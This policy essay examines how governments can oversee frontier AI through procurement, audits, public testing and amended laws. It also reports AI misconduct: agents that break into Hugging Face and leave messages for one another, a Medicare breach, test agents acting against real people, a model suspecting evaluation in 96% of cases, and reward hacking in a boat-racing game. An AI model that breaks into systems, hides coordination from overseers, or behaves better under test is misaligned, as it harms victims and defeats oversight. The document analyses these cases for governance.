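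The court did not have to decide whether Claude was safe. During oral argument in May, Katsas said the government would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The judges' uncertainty about the technology counted in the government's favour. Procurement likewise appeals to governments with few experts because they can reject a model without explaining how it works. If the ruling stands, a later administration might try to use the same power to exclude a developer for having too few safeguards, and it would need just as little technical evidence.

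Purchasing terms depend heavily on who governs. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was about six months old, and M-26-04 will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Both exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to them where practicable. The military uses that Anthropic wanted to restrict would therefore mostly fall outside the two memoranda's requirements.

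### How much does the government's business matter?

Anthropic could refuse partly because it had little revenue to lose. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while the company's revenue in 2026 has been about $33 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole amount in one year, the share would have been:

$0.2 billion ÷ $33 billion ≈ 0.6%

Civilian agencies have often paid even less. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1 per agency, presumably to win future customers. Losing a $1 contract would cost the supplier almost no immediate income. OpenAI has since moved from a flat fee to a discount based on how much agencies use its models, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). As agencies pay more, suppliers should take their threats to cancel more seriously, but agency staff will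 also depend more on the product.

However, a government can affect far more of a developer's business than its own contracts. The Pentagon's designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts (MeriTalk), and the broader ban would have forced every company with a defence contract to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. That was a much bigger threat than losing $200 million, and Anthropic still refused. A developer that felt as strongly about keeping its test results secret might also refuse to show them to a government.

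Leaving a supplier can also be slow. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and in September it announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a military data-analysis platform made by Palantir. If the Pentagon needs half a year to switch, a city government with two IT staff won't be very convincing when it threatens to leave within a month.

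Contract terms can make the threat to switch suppliers more credible. M-25-22 requires protections against lock-in, such as the ability to move data to another supplier and clear prices. An official can ask for these without knowing anything about AI safety. But if only three or four companies sell models of the quality an agency needs, and all of them reject a safety term, the agency has to drop the term, use a weaker model or do without.

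### Reaching models that are not for sale

A contract normally covers the product the customer buys. GSA's adopted clause generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and some were running an unreleased model. A clause in a ministry's ChatGPT contract would not have affected how OpenAI isolated those agents.

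A government could instead try to set conditions for the whole company, for instance by buying only from developers that let outside experts examine their internal models. American employment policy offers a precedent. From 1965, an executive order by President Lyndon Johnson barred most federal contractors from discriminating against any of their workers, including those who never worked on a government contract. Government auditors checked compliance, and companies with repeated violations could lose their contracts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

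Courts don't always allow such broad conditions. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, but several appeals courts blocked the order because they doubted that purchasing law gave a president that much power over contractors' employees. A rule about unreleased models might fare better if the government could show that the same security weaknesses threatened the products it was buying. In the EU, contract conditions must relate to what the authority is buying, and a buyer can't generally require a supplier to have a particular company-wide policy. A government there would probably need legislation to regulate unreleased models.

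### Documents from someone in the middle

Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger product, so the seller may know little more about the model than the official asking about it. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that the information available will then depend on whether the developer chooses to cooperate. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. GSA's March draft would have required the company to vouch for the developer of the underlying model, even though it uses that model under standard online terms it can't negotiate.

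Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explained that the June draft tried to reach developers through the supply chain, including those with no direct government contract. The final clause covers subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet them and collect written statements that they comply. This is fairer to small companies, but the statements a purchasing officer receives may be signed by people who never tested the model.

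A purchasing officer may find a system card as hard to judge as other officials do, even when it comes straight from the developer. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, argues that agencies need "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into usable procedures. One example would be a standard test with an agreed pass mark. It would spare thousands of purchasing officers from judging system cards themselves, but a few experts would have to first agree on the test and then keep it up to date.

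### Buying together

Small governments can get some of this help by sharing the work. American states already buy many things jointly through NASPO ValuePoint, an organisation in which one state usually leads the negotiations and others can use the resulting contract. For AI, the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José launched in 2023, offers public agencies a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete and a model vendor agreement. (It is unrelated to the think tank GovAI.)

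States can make technical checks much more affordable by sharing them. Suppose an independent test of a model costs $1 million. That is half the contract for a state that spends $2 million on the model. If twenty such states share one test, each pays $50,000, or 2.5 per cent of its contract. Together they would spend $40 million, which is still small for a leading developer, but the company would have only one set of demands to meet. The states would need to agree on those demands, which is difficult when some want stricter safeguards and others think vendors already refuse too much. A mistake in the shared test or demands would also affect all of them.

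Private companies, which provide much more of developers' revenue than governments do, can copy the terms that governments set. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing the structure of the GSA clause, which gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the replacement and a chance to test it. The March draft set a minimum of 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones. A company whose staff rely on a model would learn whether the new version was less safe before having to switch. Zava warns private buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a term, but a small business that accepts a developer's standard terms online cannot.

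If enough large customers ask for the same terms, a developer may find it easier to offer them to everyone. Computer manufacturers did something similar after President Clinton ordered federal agencies in 1993 to buy machines that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Few manufacturers wanted to make a separate product for the government, so they widely adopted the standard for their other customers too. Energy Star compliance was easier to check than AI safety is, because anyone with a cheap meter could measure how much electricity an idle computer used.

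## How much expertise do these tools still require?

No inexpensive, off-the-shelf instrument can measure AI safety, so all five tools still need someone who understands the models. How much expertise they need depends on the task. Someone has to set the rule, measure what it refers to, verify the measurement, interpret the result, enforce the rule, and revise it when it stops working. Low-expertise tools save the most effort in enforcement.

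The table estimates how much technical judgment each task takes, whether an official, a developer or an outside expert supplies it.

| Task | Compute threshold | Transparency report | Incident reporting | Liability | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Much: which number marks danger | Little for a list of topics, much for a minimum standard | Much: which events deserve a report | Little: the developer chooses its own precautions | Some: what to ask suppliers for |
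| Measuring | Some: which training steps count | Much: what the model can do | Much: spotting that something went wrong | Some: how large the damage was | Little for paperwork, much for tests |
| Verifying | Much: whether the total is true | Much: whether the claims are true | Much: whether anything is missing | Much: what caused the harm | Much: whether the supplier's documents are right |
| Interpreting | Much: how dangerous a model above the line is | Much: whether the precautions are adequate | Much: whether an event is routine or new | Much for negligence, little for strict liability | Much: whether a test score is good enough |
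| Enforcing | Little: compare two numbers | Little for missing documents, much for conditional promises | Little for late reports, much for hidden incidents | Little once a court has ruled | Little: suspend or end the contract |
| Revising | Much: where to move the number | Some: which topics to add | Some: which events to add | Some: courts adjust case by case | Little: change the next contract |

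### Where the judgment comes back

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four ways to regulate AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether the necessary technology existed and whether an agency could run the scheme. They thought disclosure required fairly little expertise from an agency, because it can demand everything "material" and leave the company to work out what that includes. But an agency that doesn't know what companies are building may not know what to ask for.

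Even deciding what counts as AI can be hard. A team of about thirty Stanford students needed more than a year to list the uses of AI across US federal agencies, partly because officials had different ideas of what the term covered. A 2020 executive order then told agencies to publish their own lists, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system until academics noticed. A law on frontier models avoids much of this difficulty because it covers only a few companies, whose products everyone agrees are AI.

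Verification takes a lot of judgment for every tool, and in some cases nobody has known how to do it. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared European, American and Chinese rules with the tools that researchers had at the time. The EU and the United States both wanted developers to report very large training runs, for example, but there was no method for detecting an unreported run. One proposal was to build chips that count or limit their own operations. The AI Act also requires developers to evaluate risky models using state-of-the-art methods, but for many kinds of risk no evaluations existed. Where they did exist, researchers were often unsure whether they measured the intended danger.

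Testing has improved a lot since then, especially for cyberattacks. Outsiders can still be badly wrong about training compute, as Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 showed.

People sometimes compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, and Guha and colleagues think the comparison reveals a weakness. Although any shopper can read a label, checking its accuracy requires a laboratory. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry, because federal agencies had stopped sampling products at random.

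Enforcement can fail even when it needs no expertise. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must record their results in a federal database, and late sponsors can be fined thousands of dollars a day. A clerk can see which results are missing, yet almost 55 per cent of the trials in one sample had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Hiring more scientists would not have solved the problem, because the officials already knew who was late.

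Governments can teach interpretation, up to a point. When food-safety inspectors looked at identical conditions, they disagreed 60 per cent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. But inspectors had a written health code and plenty of kitchens to practise on, while officials who read safety frameworks have only a handful of examples and no agreed standard for what makes a good one.

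### Paying auditors to check

A government that can't verify developers' claims can require them to hire someone who can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check these claims using confidential information, including training records, the inner workings of models, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its employees use, which California's public transparency reports leave out.

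Audits vary in how much confidence they justify, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. AAL-2 gives auditors more access to confidential information and a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but unless the methods improve, its auditors won't be able to rule out such deception.

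Audits are most likely to go wrong when the audited company controls them. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, HireVue seems to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and it made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, chose its auditors' questions and then lobbied for the New York City law requiring such audits.

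The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In a trial by Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A government could copy the whole arrangement by charging every AI developer a fee, choosing the auditors itself and paying a separate team to repeat some of the tests.

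Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can do one another's work, and frontier AI doesn't have one. Brundage and colleagues list a shortage of auditors among the most urgent obstacles to their plan. Auditors need the same skills as developers' safety teams and often come from them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, whose agents METR investigated after the Hugging Face break-in. Such experience helps auditors notice what is missing, but relying on people who have it leaves much of the checking to a small group of former colleagues.

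Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both a stake in the plan and relevant experience. Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who are also authors, disagree sharply about liability. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, but independent auditing seems to appeal to people who otherwise want quite different laws.

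Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of accounting firms. The United States created the board after the Enron accounting scandal, and Guha and colleagues cite evidence that its inspections improved audits. But the board still expected to find deficiencies in about 40 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2022, even though accountants had been auditing companies for well over a century and had detailed standards to follow.

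AI auditors have few standards to apply. New York City twice delayed enforcing its law requiring audits of automated hiring tools while it answered questions about what the audits had to measure. Standards bodies could help, but having one engineer take part can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, which favours large firms. An auditor can instead check whether a company follows its own internal controls, as in SOC 2 certification for cybersecurity. This requires no agreement about how to measure danger, but a company with weak controls can pass.

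### Licensing private regulators

Auditors only report what they find, but *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that private experts also write the detailed rules. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators that could achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, which would monitor the developer and could fine it if the government allowed. Ball's proposal, by contrast, would make private oversight voluntary and reward developers who chose it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire a regulator.

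One proposed example is testing models for bioweapons risk. A government would appoint experts to license testing companies, and a company would qualify only if its work "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what that phrase meant and raise the requirements as methods improved. Testing companies would then compete for developers' business on cost and efficiency, while the licence is meant to maintain the quality of the tests.

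Buying expertise works only if the government notices when its quality falls. The government could count accidents to check how safe self-driving cars are, but it would need to find flaws in tests for bioweapons risk before an attack happened. Its own experts would therefore have to judge the tests, which takes much the same knowledge that the government wanted to buy. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would still need to hire more technical staff.

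Hadfield and Clark's system of private regulators also looks much better suited to the many banks and employers that use AI than to the few companies that train the most capable models. They suggest that an agency might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With only six frontier developers, this would save the agency almost no work. Each regulator would also have only one or two customers and could hardly afford to lose one. Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition between regulators could fail if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI.

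### Evaluators inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would reduce the need for private auditors. Congress has not passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Other industries already have something similar. American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A permanent team learns how a company works, what records it keeps and whom to ask when a figure looks odd. Such a team might have connected the early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

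An evaluator inside Anthropic could also check the measurements the company plans to publish, such as the share of its research that AI now does. Without an evaluator there, officials would have to trust the company's figures.

Teams of 20 at six companies would require 120 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $36 million, more than three times the budget of the federal testing centre. The government could charge the companies, as financial regulators often do. Anthropic's share would be $6 million, or about 0.02 per cent of its 2026 revenue. Recruiting the staff would be much harder than paying for them, because the developers want the same specialists and can pay far more than the agency.

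Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share their views or hope to work with them later. For similar reasons, the US nuclear regulator has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one plant. Evaluators would also depend on the company's employees to find and explain the relevant records. An auditor has the same problem, but an evaluator who stays for years has more chances to notice an omission.

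### What public testers find

A government can also do the testing itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the science and technology department, tests frontier models before and after release. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Many test networks contain a deliberate flaw for the model to find, but the institute's staff reviewed this network's security and planted none.

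GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), while the institute put the median cost at $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run too, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, never did. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but such a consistent result is still informative. If the model's true success rate under these conditions were 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be only about one in 20:

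0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The test showed that the model can find and exploit a route that nobody had set up for it, but the conditions favoured it. The testers had disabled its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that a customer using the public version could break into a well-guarded bank.

A compute threshold would not reveal this difference. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are both above 10²⁶ FLOP, a law based on compute treats them alike, although one always broke in and the other never did. A transparency report might reveal it, if the developer ran a hard enough test and published the result. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute says its results support that rating.

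Independent confirmation is still useful, especially since OpenAI declined in July to say whether its models met the same standard. The institute also gave network operators an idea of how much time and money an attack might take. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

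Testing what a model would choose to do is harder than testing what it can do. In December the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The figure doesn't prove that this happened, but it makes a good score weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, which an official who received only the score would have no way of knowing.

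Developers can find this problem too. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). A public tester adds a second opinion and doesn't sell models.

Public experts make serious mistakes too. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. Its staff had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and introduced real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A country that sets up a testing centre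 has to secure it about as carefully as a developer secures its own laboratory.

The institute also depends on developers to cooperate, because no British AI law obliges a company to hand over an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

### Two models withdrawn in June

The US government has shown that it can stop a model without explaining why it is dangerous. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October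 2026) describes the withdrawal and the order, and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

Export law makes this kind of quick action easier. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for a particular product without first publishing a general rule, as it did with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

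The government published no technical criteria for withdrawing Anthropic's models or for letting them return. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Officials may have had good evidence, and secrecy can be reasonable if the details would help an attacker. But other developers could not learn what to fix in their own models, and nobody outside government could judge whether the danger had passed by July 1 or had ever been serious enough to justify the order. By contrast, the British institute can describe what a model did and how much the attack cost, but it cannot order a developer to withdraw the model.

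### States that host no developer

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory to inspect. They can still make rules for companies that sell there, but a developer may stay out of a small market. Meta withheld a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty about European regulation. The EU has about 450 million people, so a country of five million has much less bargaining power.

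Such a country gains little from writing its own compute threshold. It could apply its rules to any model that the European Commission lists as posing systemic risk and leave the accounting of training compute to the Commission, though it would then inherit any mistakes in that accounting. It could also require data centres on its territory to report customers that rent enough chips for a frontier training run, which would give it information that even the developer's home government may not have.

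A small team can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California requires developers to publish for free. The EU requires more detailed reports, but they are confidential, so the team would have to ask developers for copies or persuade the AI Office to share what it has learned. Even without those reports, the team could compare the public documents with what the same companies promise local customers.

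Governments can improve incident reporting with little effort. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI emailed a general public inbox, where a message can easily wait for days. A government can publish the address of an office that answers at any hour. It can also require anyone who sells AI services in the country to report harm to local systems. The EU already regulates foreign developers that sell there, and it requires those covered by its rules for general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

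Victims can usually sue at home for harm they suffered there, but collecting money from a company with no local assets is difficult. The EU's revised product liability rules address this by making importers liable for defective products when the manufacturer is outside the EU. A smaller state could copy that rule or require foreign AI companies to carry insurance that pays local victims, though some companies might leave in response to either measure.

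A government needs no authority over a developer to set procurement rules, because it is choosing what to buy for itself. A small country could adopt the EU's model clauses or buy jointly with its neighbours. It could also accept only products whose developers have passed an audit that a larger government recognises.

A country can use test results that others publish. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a less wealthy state could license private regulators that richer countries have already vetted, and still change its mind later. But foreign testers are unlikely to check everything the country needs. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in a language with few speakers, and a test on an imaginary British company won't show whether an agent could break into the country's own tax system. A few local specialists could test for both problems with models that anyone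 can buy.

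## Can these rules keep up with the technology?

A government can borrow tests and auditors, but it still has to apply laws written before anyone had seen the models in question. The United States had this problem with supercomputers in the 1990s. It restricted their export to countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, and it defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As foreign manufacturers began to sell faster machines, the government raised the limit six times, from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 in 2000, which nearly doubled it every year on average.

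By then, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could get around any limit by buying enough machines below it. Raising the limit again would not have fixed this, but the government kept using MTOPS until 2006.

### How a rule comes to miss its purpose

The supercomputer case comes from Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. They call a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They took the idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would have to race to get them. Instead, the agent drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses over and over, and never finished the course.

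Few proxies fit perfectly, and a poor fit can be worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is much easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60. A poor fit becomes a problem when the rule covers so much or so little that it defeats its purpose. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, and its definition accidentally included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

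The opposite happened to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties to the music industry. Congress expected digital tape to take over and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied its music from a computer, an appeals court held that the Act didn't cover it. The law was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

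In all these cases, lawmakers knew what they wanted to control. Congress understood in 1992 that people would copy music, but it regulated the wrong machine as a proxy for copying. California's compute threshold can fail in the same way, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

A law can also fail because a danger appears that none of its clauses describes, so the law has no proxy for it. This failure is harder to notice than an outdated proxy. An official who suspects that a compute threshold is out of date can test a few models just below it to see whether any are dangerous, but there is no equivalent check for a danger that nobody has thought of. It is also harder to repair, because someone has to write a new definition instead of changing a number.

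### Who can change the rules

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without new legislation, and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. It uses a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power in the original law. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A correction therefore takes three to six months once the Commission has drafted it. To draft it well, officials have to know what models of different sizes can do. The Commission cannot use this power to give developers a new duty, though it can designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

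California's procedure is slower. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, based on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups, according to the Governor of California (2025). The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Under the statute, the department reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which concern whom the law covers. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are not included, so the yearly review checks whether the law's threshold is out of date rather than looking for new dangers.

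The department can only advise, because the final law leaves it to the legislature to update the definition of a large developer. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general do so by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a change based on advice given in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. A bill with an urgency clause takes effect sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

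New York's new office for frontier AI can write rules under the RAISE Act from 2027. State agencies in New York must usually allow 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, and 45 more if they change it substantially. In an emergency, they can adopt a rule immediately for up to 90 days. The office could therefore add an item to developers' reports within a few months, if its staff knew what to ask for. But an agency generally cannot override a number or definition in the statute, so the legislature would still have to correct a badly chosen threshold.

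Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026, and had passed none of them. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the regulator would have to decide:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for verification, so it asks the least of officials.
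- The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but requires government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and somebody in government has to decide when to refuse.
- The SAFE AI Act requires models to meet standards that the government sets, and has the government test them itself.

The regulator could then update its own requirements without returning to Congress, but most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold over those 18 months.

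A determined agency can act much faster than this. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia lowered the data-exchange speed of two of its chips below one of the rule's limits and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the department extended the rule to the modified chips, and the change took effect within a week of being announced. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The correction had taken a year, however, almost all of it before the announcement.

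*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, disputes the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and warns against legislating out of fear. Nevada's first law on driverless cars illustrates the danger. But the argument is stronger against rules that prescribe how to build a product than against a duty to report an accident. Delay also has drawbacks. The United States, for example, kept an almost meaningless limit on computer exports for nearly seven years.

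### Amending California's law

The proposals to amend SB 53 after the break-in at Hugging Face show how slowly a law is revised even when almost everyone agrees that something went wrong. OpenAI proposed its changes on August 21, 2026, a month after announcing that its agents were responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The legislature was in the last days of its session, as The Next Web noted, and did not amend SB 53.

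In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described a duty to notify victims, which the company had also advocated in California. If a developer's models circumvented an organisation's security controls and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to give the organisation prompt written notice.

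This would have helped Hugging Face, and the Australian government once OpenAI had found the Medicare breach. It would probably not cover the visa applications that one of Anthropic's models filed, because the model used a public form and didn't bypass any security. Nor would it cover agents leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI, which was the earliest warning of the break-in. The state would need little expertise to apply such a rule, because the developer would do the monitoring and decide what was material.

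On September 18, Governor Newsom issued an executive order giving California's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to report on at least four possible changes: placing independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having them check developers' safety documents, requiring a tested "kill switch", and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The results, which he published on November 18, went further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. The order had not included such a cap among the changes to be studied.

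The outside advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, three of them professors and two with experience in the White House. They advised the state for two months, which is long enough to identify what a law lacks, but setting and updating safety standards would take a permanent staff. The independent verifiers don't exist yet either. Under SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, the state will approve them, but the criteria are not due until May 1, 2027. Moses points out that the law does not require any developer to use a verifier.

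On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan turned part of this into a bill, AB 1. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill, which would amend SB 53. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. The table compares the bill with the earlier proposals.

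| Gap in SB 53 | OpenAI, August and September | State report, November | AB 1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that injure nobody | Monitor for them and tell the victim | Wider reporting to the state | Report to the state within 24 hours |
| Incidents confined to the developer's own systems | Not covered | Depends on the new definition | Depends on the new definition |
| Models used only inside the company | Monitoring during training and testing | Independent testing at every stage | Risk assessment before internal use |
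| No state power to stop a model | Not covered | Emergency shutdown | Emergency orders |
| AI that does AI research | National measures, not a state rule | Power to impose a cap | No cap in the published summary |

AB 1 also changes the size test. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever their revenue.

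Other parts of the bill take much more technical knowledge to apply than a spending test does. A report filed within 24 hours will often be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, spent weeks working out what its agents had done. Someone at Cal OES would have to decide from a few paragraphs, perhaps overnight, whether to order the company to contain the incident. State-assigned evaluators inside the large developers could help, if California can recruit them.

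Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think states offer the best chance of fast action. They note that California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working with the legislature in January on the November recommendations. But if AB 1 passes in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it would take effect in January 2028, almost eighteen months after the break-in, which is about as long as the delay in the SAFE AI Act. With an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds majority, it could take effect in the spring. For this amendment, winning that majority may therefore matter more than the choice between state and federal law.

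### Models that stay inside the company

Lawmakers wrote the first frontier AI laws mainly with products in mind. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but late amendments removed that duty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. British MPs have noticed the same weakness in the United Kingdom's arrangements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training, and a power to stop, among ten gaps.

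The federal bills treat these models differently. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model both before the company uses it internally and before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research might never need it. That difference will become very important if developers stop selling their best models, as some of their employees have suggested.

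A rule about internal use also has to define when use begins. Developers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training. If an engineer briefly trying one counts as internal use, a company could have to produce hundreds of risk assessments a year. If only company-wide use counts, the rule might not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them rather than using them. Drafters need to understand how laboratories work to set a sensible threshold between these two, and the right threshold may shift as laboratories change their practices.

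### AI that does AI research

Companies increasingly use their internal models to develop the next ones. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. Lehane wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, but that agents could already complete some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. In November, Hashim and colleagues reported that some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as the following summer.

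None of SB 53's main triggers fits this risk well. When a model improves a training method at an engineer's request, nobody has released a product, suffered an injury or lost control of anything, so there is no incident to report. But the work could eventually produce a successor that its developers don't understand well enough to control. By then the state may have little time to respond, and the developer may know less about its own models than it does today, so it would have less to report.

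Legislators have started to write rules for recursive self-improvement. The revised FRONTIER Act adds it as a category of catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would let the federal testing centre require developers to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues also mention limiting how much of its compute a company may use for research and development.

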